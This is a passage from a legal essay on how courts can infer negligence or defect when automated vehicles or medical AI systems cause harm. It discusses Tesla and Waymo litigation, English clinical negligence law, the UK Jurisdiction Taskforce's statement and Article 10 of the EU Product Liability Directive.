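A detailed log can rule out the doctrine, as the known tyre failure did in *Barkway*. If a log shows that a car detected a cyclist and classified them as a plastic bag, the court knows the immediate cause but not whether better testing would have caught the error. To show that, the claimant needs the company's test results and records of earlier incidents, which the event data recorder does not contain.

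The company usually holds all of this. Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, advises lawyers suing Waymo, the robotaxi operator, to immediately send a letter demanding that it preserve the sensor data, the video and the logs of its remote assistants. Cowan expects Waymo to object that much of the material is proprietary, and recommends asking the court for a protective order so the claimant's side can see it in confidence. Casey thinks manufacturers have every reason to keep careful records, because most records will show they were not at fault. That is true on average, but a manufacturer has the opposite incentive in the few cases where the records would show that it was at fault.

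The doctrine is therefore easier to justify when the log is missing than when it is complete. If a company could easily have saved the data and has no good explanation for losing it, a jury can reasonably suspect that the data would have helped the claimant. But if the crash destroyed the recorder, the jury can infer very little from the missing data.

### When a human shares the driving

Casey distinguishes "open-loop" accidents, in which a person still had a duty to step in, from "closed-loop" accidents, in which the automated system had taken over the task completely. The category depends on the task that went wrong, not on how automated the car is overall. Brown's crash was open-loop because he was supposed to be watching the road. If software had suddenly driven the same car into the truck, giving him no chance to react, the crash would have been closed-loop.

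The control condition is much easier to meet in a closed-loop accident, and the log can help to show whether an accident was closed-loop. In a fatal Texas crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that a Tesla driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, so it would have been a mistake to infer fault by Tesla from the crash alone.

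But a driver's failure to step in does not clear the manufacturer, because people are bad at supervising a machine that nearly always works. After Brown's death, the NTSB criticised Tesla for having too few safeguards against misuse. Casey's distinction is also hard to apply. The Cruise car that hit Nilsson had a safety driver whose job was to watch constantly, yet Casey calls the accident closed-loop because the car gave no warning or takeover request.

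Even a thorough investigation can leave it unclear how to divide the blame. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona at night. The police chief said she had come out of the shadows and no human could have reacted in time. Casey points out that a human driver was the wrong comparison, because lidar and radar work in the dark, and says investigators later blamed Uber. Dickinson thinks even the detailed investigation may not have been enough to separate failures of human oversight from failures of the sensors' programming or the AI.

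### *Benavides v Tesla*

The best-known recent verdict on Autopilot came in a case where the driver and the software shared the driving and the parties disputed the data. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

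Before the trial, Tesla said it did not have the detailed data the car had recorded around the time of the crash. An expert working for the claimants recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it. Most injured people could not pay for that kind of search, so a claimant may not see a log even when one exists.

The claimants argued specific theories of defective design rather than asking the jury to infer a defect from the crash alone. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* explains that the judge let these theories go to trial. One was that Tesla allowed drivers to turn on Autopilot where it was not designed to work, such as the two-lane road where McGee crashed. A claimant can make that argument without understanding the neural network, because a limit on where the system operates is an ordinary engineering choice.

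In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. FreightWaves' *Autonomous trucking faces growing product liability risks* puts the award at $43 million for pain and suffering and $200 million in punitive damages. The judge rejected Tesla's challenges to the verdict on 19 February 2026, according to Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked a federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

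Other juries have sided with Tesla. Fortune (2023) reported that Tesla won the first trial over a claim that Autopilot caused a death, in which two surviving passengers sought $400 million. These verdicts don't establish what a crash with Autopilot on usually proves.

### Paying without proof of fault

Law professors Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin would make manufacturers of highly automated vehicles pay for crashes without proof of fault, so courts would not need to infer it. As Casey describes their argument, disputes about careless drivers will give way to disputes about obscure differences between algorithms, which courts will find slow and expensive to resolve. A rule that ignores fault would avoid that expense and place the cost of crashes on companies that can bear it.

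Casey objects that human drivers still cause most of these collisions. In Arizona, a driver ran a red light, swerved across three lanes and hit a Waymo van. If Waymo had to pay for such accidents, careless drivers would avoid paying for the harm they cause, and rides in safer cars would become more expensive. Casey also expects operators to insure their passengers, as Uber and Lyft do, so that companies, rather than injured customers, would litigate the complicated cases.

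The insurance point does little for pedestrians and motorcyclists. As for bad drivers, Abraham and Rabin's rule could include a defence for accidents that the injured person caused. Casey concedes that this would help but says it would bring fault back in. But it would bring back only the claimant's fault, for which crash logs are good evidence. The court would no longer have to decide whether the manufacturer had tested its software carefully enough. Judging by the California reports, using the logs to establish the claimant's fault seems better than using them to infer the manufacturer's negligence. However, manufacturers would also pay for crashes that no reasonable care could have prevented.

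Mark Geistfeld, another law professor, would protect manufacturers instead, by ruling out liability for defective design once their vehicles were at least twice as safe as conventional ones. Casey replies that this threshold is arbitrary. Horse-drawn vehicles in Chicago in 1916 had almost seven times the death rate of the city's cars in 1997, so a similar rule would have given carmakers immunity long ago. A fleet's safety record is useful evidence about its maker, but a fleet with a good average can still have a fault that the maker could easily have fixed.

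### Leaving it to the courts

Dickinson thinks that legislators should mostly stay out of this. When elevators were new, frightened legislatures passed detailed rules that soon looked silly, including a Minnesota law that required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people. Dickinson argues that general negligence and product liability law handled elevators and can handle AI. If a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there and nobody can say why, courts could:

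- leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance;
- impose strict liability;
- apply res ipsa loquitur;
- ask whether the AI causes less harm than the weighted average for humans and other AI systems doing the same task, as Mihailis Diamantis proposes.

Dickinson does not choose among these, although the victim of the swerving car gets nothing under the first and wins under the second. Dickinson also describes res ipsa loquitur as shifting the burden of proof to the defendant, which is not the rule in most states. The difference can decide a case. Law360's *Fla. Panel Nixes Negligence Inference In Motorcycle Crash* reports that a Florida appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had told jurors they could infer a motorcyclist's negligence unless he proved otherwise.

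Judges can develop the law only if cases reach them, and many of these cases don't. Waymo's terms require account holders to take injury claims to private arbitration, although Cowan notes that pedestrians and others without an account can still go to court. In September 2026, Tesla settled another lawsuit over a death involving Autopilot (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). A limited search found no ruling or pleading from 2025 or 2026 that applied res ipsa loquitur to an automated vehicle. Cowan's guide recommends alleging particular failures instead, such as poor supervision of remote assistants or ignoring earlier incidents. That is probably the better strategy for a lawyer who can get the company's records.

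## Medical AI, divided control and presumptions set by statute

A patient's records can show that a program missed a tumour as clearly as a car's log can show that the car left its lane. But the miss is weaker evidence of carelessness than the lane departure, because good doctors and good programs also miss tumours. The patient also has to decide whom to sue, since the doctor, the hospital and the developer all had a part in the diagnosis.

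In *Clinical Negligence in an Age of Machine Learning*, Bartlett (2024) reviews the options under English law and concludes that the patient should sue the hospital and rely on res ipsa loquitur.

### Why the hospital is the defendant

Bartlett considers systems that only give advice, so that a doctor makes the final decision and answers for it. Bartlett thinks the doctor's control is a legal fiction in practice. For example, a junior doctor in a crowded emergency department knows that the system has regulatory approval and diagnoses as accurately as an experienced specialist. The system gives a recommendation without reasons, and the doctor can't question it as they could a colleague. People short of time also tend to trust computers too much, a habit known as automation bias. Bartlett therefore argues that doctors should not ordinarily be found negligent for following AI advice that turns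 out to be wrong.

Some advice should still make a doctor suspicious. One program for predicting deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low risk. Hospitals had been sending those patients straight to intensive care, where they did so well that the data made asthma look protective. A doctor who sent an asthmatic patient home on that advice might well be negligent. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that whether a doctor can reasonably rely on a tool depends partly on institutional approval. If a body such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence recommends a tool, relying on it is normally reasonable, but not for patients on whom nobody has validated it.

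Bartlett thinks the developer probably owes the patient no duty of care. The main precedent against this is *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a ginger beer manufacturer owed a duty to a woman who found a decomposed snail in her drink. The bottle was opaque, so the café owner could not have seen the snail. Bartlett replies that ginger beer should never contain snails, whereas a hospital may sensibly use an imperfect program if it makes fewer mistakes than doctors. The developer can also argue that a doctor stood between the program and the patient.

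Showing that the developer owed a duty of care is the least secure step in the argument. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice that explains how English law applies to new technology, published a Legal Statement on liability for AI harms. As A&O Shearman's *AI liability* summarises it, the developer of a tool for reading scans may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. Many opaque tools could fit that description. Still, the hospital is easier to sue, because it undoubtedly owes its patients a duty and is liable for the negligence of its staff.

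### The "reasonable computer"

English courts usually judge a doctor by asking whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the doctor did, and whether that opinion is logical. Some scholars would similarly judge a program against a "reasonable computer", meaning a comparable AI system doing the same job.

Bartlett objects that two systems can both be 99% accurate and still fail different patients. Suppose each reads the same 10,000 patients' scans and gets 100 wrong. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong about only about one patient. For each of the other 99 patients the first system fails, an expert could truthfully testify that a comparable system would have read the scan correctly. The same is true of the second system's errors, yet neither system is worse than the other. Real systems misread some of the same scans, so their errors would overlap more,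 but disagreement between two good systems would still be weak evidence that either is substandard.

Comparing the program with a doctor does not help much either. Some programs can find patterns that no doctor could see, such as signs of an irregular heartbeat in data from a watch. It is also odd to call a program unreasonable. We call a doctor's mistake negligent because the doctor should have acted differently. But hospitals generally use "locked" systems, whose internal numbers stay fixed after training, so the system would make the same mistake again if it received the same scan.

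These objections rule out using the reasonable computer to judge a single diagnosis, but it can still be used to judge a system's record. If a hospital's program misses 5% of tumours and an affordable rival misses 1%, the hospital should have to explain why it didn't switch. Bartlett accepts that a hospital may be at fault for keeping an obsolete system. Berz likewise suggests that patients could use population-wide data to show that a system repeatedly fails in the same way. An average may not reveal such failures, since a program that is 99% accurate overall may do much worse on dark skin.

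### Applying the doctrine to a hospital

Bartlett thinks res ipsa loquitur lets a patient harmed by an inexplicable AI error argue negligence without showing what a doctor or another program would have done. If a hospital sends a seriously ill patient home because of such an error, the patient can say that this does not ordinarily happen without negligence.

But the doctrine's first condition itself requires a comparison with what happens when hospitals are careful. Inferring negligence from a misread scan just because such errors are rare repeats the mistake in *Dacus*. Berz makes much the same objection, noting that even validated systems produce false positives and false negatives, so an error does not by itself justify inferring negligence.

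The inference is much stronger for some other failures. A hospital may attach a program's result to the wrong patient, or use a program on children when its maker tested it only on adults. Ordinary checks should prevent these mistakes almost every time, and those checks don't require understanding a neural network.

Bartlett's best comparison is with patients under anaesthetic. Bartlett describes an unconscious patient as inside a black box and a patient harmed by AI as outside one. In *Saunders v Leeds Western Health Authority*, a four-year-old girl's heart stopped during routine hip surgery. She could not say what had gone wrong, but the judge accepted evidence that a fit child's heart does not stop under anaesthetic if the staff take proper care. In *Cassidy*, the patient with the stiff fingers did not have to say which member of staff had been careless.

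The two patients are equally ignorant, but the case in *Saunders* also rested on evidence that proper care reliably prevents the accident. A patient whose tumour a program missed usually has no such evidence.

### Who controls the system?

The control condition causes a different problem. Bartlett argues that the hospital controls an AI system because it decides where and when to use it and can always switch it off. The hospital has a duty to switch it off if staff come to doubt its accuracy. The hospital may reply that its doctors can't inspect the model and that the developer has to monitor and update it. The developer may say that it never decided which patients the system would assess. In construction cases, the doctrine has sometimes failed because complicated contracts allowed each firm to deny sole control, and Bartlett worries that patients could lose in the same way.

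*AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper by the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, describes the same division of control. A hospital can stop using a diagnostic system but may have had little say in its design. A company that prepared the training data may greatly influence what the system does without ever dealing with a patient.

An off switch gives the hospital control over only some of the possible causes. The hospital could have prevented the error by not using the system, but it may have had no reason to stop before the error happened. The switch therefore supports an inference about how the hospital chose, tested and monitored the system, but not about how the developer trained it. An American court could follow *Gilbert* and let a jury infer negligence against two defendants who share responsibility. In England, a patient may do better relying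 on the duty the hospital owes.

If a patient does raise the inference, the hospital could use the last of the answers listed in *Ratcliffe* and show that it took all reasonable care, for example by using an approved system exactly as its instructions required. Bartlett answers that the hospital chose to bring a partly autonomous tool into its decisions, and that serious misdiagnoses don't ordinarily happen without negligence. The second point assumes what the patient has to prove. Bartlett is more persuasive in suggesting that a hospital should justify its use of the system as a whole by explaining how the developer trained it, why the hospital considered it reliable and for which patients it should not be used. A hospital that never asked about those limits would struggle to show reasonable care.

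The hospital could also blame the developer, but it would need evidence, and would have as much trouble getting it as the patient would.

Bartlett calls the doctrine the "least bad option" for patients but sees two problems with it. Because judges have so much discretion in applying it, they may confine it to extreme errors that a hospital can hardly defend. Lawyers would also find it harder to predict the outcome of a case and therefore to settle it. Confining the doctrine to gross errors would be partly right, but the better test is whether care reliably prevents the error.

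### The Legal Statement

The Taskforce is much more confident about the existing law. It published its Statement on 7 July 2026, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The Taskforce's chair, the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, wants lawyers to explain how the law will treat these harms. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (2026), he argued that knowing who is liable will help give other industries the confidence to adopt AI. The Statement does not bind any court, though Mills & Reeve expects it to influence judges (*FutureProof*, 2026).

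Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the Taskforce said in its draft that the problems of proof caused by opacity are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other areas, and largely kept its position in the final version. The Taskforce sees no conceptual reason why negligence cannot cover AI failures, although the law "does not appear to have been so applied to date" (quoted in the Law Gazette).

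The lawyers who have summarised the Statement do not mention res ipsa loquitur, but they describe other ways to fill a gap in the evidence. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) explains "claimant benevolence", which comes from *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010). The employer in that case had not carried out the noise assessments required by law, so the court viewed the employee's evidence generously and the employer's critically. A court could take the same approach to a developer that should have recorded a system's inputs but didn't.

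This inference starts from the missing record rather than from the accident, so it is useful even when careful hospitals often have the same accident. But Berz contrasts *Keefe* with *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), in which the court refused to draw an inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. The inference is also limited when a hospital saves every input and output, because the hospital has kept its records even if nobody can explain how the network got from one to the other.

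The Taskforce also expects experts to fill gaps with experiments. An AI system has an advantage here over a flour barrel, because an expert can run it again with a different scan, or with a safeguard that the developer left out, and see whether the answer changes. However, the patient needs access to the version that made the error. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) also warns that it may be hard to reproduce the output the system would have given if staff had used it properly.

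The rule on "material contribution" may also make causation easier to prove. Suppose a data company mislabels scans, a developer skips a test and a hospital ignores warnings, and any two of these lapses would have been enough to cause a misdiagnosis. Each defendant can truthfully say that the patient would have suffered the same harm without its own lapse. Each can still be liable under English law for contributing to the damage, and the Taskforce sees no reason in principle to treat AI differently. It also points to *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), where scientists could not tell which exposure to asbestos had caused a cancer, and the court accepted proof that the employer's breach had materially increased the risk.

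Both rules help a patient prove that a developer's carelessness made a difference, which is the problem that worried Ramakrishnan, but neither helps prove the carelessness itself. In the example, the patient must first find out about the labels, the test and the warnings.

### A duty that the hospital cannot hand over

The most important addition to the final Statement may be its discussion of non-delegable duties. A hospital remains responsible for its duty to patients even when it gives the work to somebody else. The Taskforce says that a National Health Service trust using an outside company's diagnostic tool cannot escape liability by blaming the company for a defect. A&O Shearman's lawyers read this to mean that the trust could be liable for a fault in the tool even if it took all reasonable steps itself. The trust could then ask the developer to contribute to the damages.

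This would largely settle the argument about control. The patient would not have to show whether the hospital or the developer made the mistake, and the hospital could not defeat the claim by proving that it had acted properly.

It is less clear whether a patient must still show that somebody was careless. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the leading case on non-delegable duties, the Supreme Court held that a council could be liable for the negligence of contractors who ran a school swimming lesson. The council's duty was to see that care was taken, not to guarantee that no child would be hurt. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, a patient must show that the developer or someone else was negligent, and would lose if everyone had been careful and the program made one of its expected errors. If courts instead treat any fault in the tool as a breach, the patient need not show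 negligence. The narrower reading fits the existing law better. It would also leave a useful role for res ipsa loquitur, because the patient could use the accident to show that someone in the chain was probably careless without having to identify who.

### The Law Commission's doubts

The Law Commission had been more worried about opacity a year earlier. It warned of "liability gaps", in which an AI system causes harm and no person is liable. In its example, a household robot injures an infant while cleaning. The makers have tested it rigorously and followed every applicable standard, and nobody can tell whether the robot mistook the child for rubbish or decided that the house would stay cleaner without the child's mess. This kind of injury is foreseeable, but if the makers took all reasonable precautions, they did not breach their duty and the family's negligence claim fails.

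The Commission did not conclude that every such gap needs filling, since the law also leaves many injuries caused by people uncompensated. Its stronger point is that a victim may need expensive experts to work out what a system did, and developers may refuse to release the technical details because they are trade secrets.

The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks. The Taskforce is probably right that judges already have the rules they need to decide a well-prepared case. But experiments on a medical AI system cost money and require the developer's cooperation, so the rules are of little use to a patient who lacks either.

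Strict liability fills little of this gap in Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes it on producers of defective products, but probably doesn't cover software supplied on its own. Clyde & Co's lawyers explain that a scanner with built-in AI might count as a product, while a chatbot that a doctor consults might not. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act.

### Article 10 of the EU directive

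The European Union has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that anyone was careless.

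Article 10 makes the proof easier. A court must presume that the product was defective if any of these is true:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when the directive requires it to.
- The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

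The first presumption gives Bramwell's idea legal force. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure, with protection for trade secrets. A company that refuses faces a presumption against it.

The presumption about malfunctions is the closest to res ipsa loquitur. The directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. The Law Commission's robot would probably qualify, and the makers' careful testing would not be a defence, because the question is whether the robot was safe enough. A missed tumour is a harder case, because a program that everyone knows to be 99% accurate has not obviously malfunctioned when it makes one of its expected errors.

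For less obvious cases, Article 10 also requires the court to presume the defect, the causal link or both when the claimant meets two conditions. Even after disclosure, the claimant must face excessive difficulty in proving them, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and must show that what they can't fully prove is at least likely. Claimants can establish the difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. This presumption helps most in countries such as Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact. It would add little in England, where claimants only have to prove that a fact is more likely than not. A separate presumption covers causation when the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind that typically results from it.

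The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by showing that the product was as safe as people could expect or that something else caused the injury. It can also dispute that the claimant faced excessive difficulty. The directive also normally excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence. Developers of opaque systems will probably rely on that defence often.

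Article 10 mainly helps patients against manufacturers. A hospital that only uses a program is not its manufacturer, so a claim against the hospital still depends on national law. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault, but has withdrawn it. The directive would have let courts presume that a defendant's proven fault had caused an AI system's output, and presume fault itself in some cases where the defendant withheld evidence. It would have done little for Bartlett's patients, because it excluded cases in which a person considered an AI system's advice and then acted on it. Berz criticises the assumption behind this exclusion, that such cases are no harder than ordinary negligence claims.

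The common-law inference and Article 10 therefore reach different conclusions from similar evidence:

| | Common-law inference | Article 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the claimant shows** | An accident of a kind that ordinarily results from negligence, with other responsible causes sufficiently ruled out | Undisclosed evidence, a broken safety rule or an obvious malfunction; or excessive difficulty of proof and a likely defect or causal link |
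| **What the court infers** | That the defendant was negligent; in England and most American states the court may infer this but need not | That the product was defective, that the defect caused the damage, or both, depending on the presumption; the court must presume it |
| **How the defendant answers** | With a plausible innocent explanation, or proof that it took reasonable care | With evidence that the product was not defective or did not cause the damage; proof of reasonable care is not enough |
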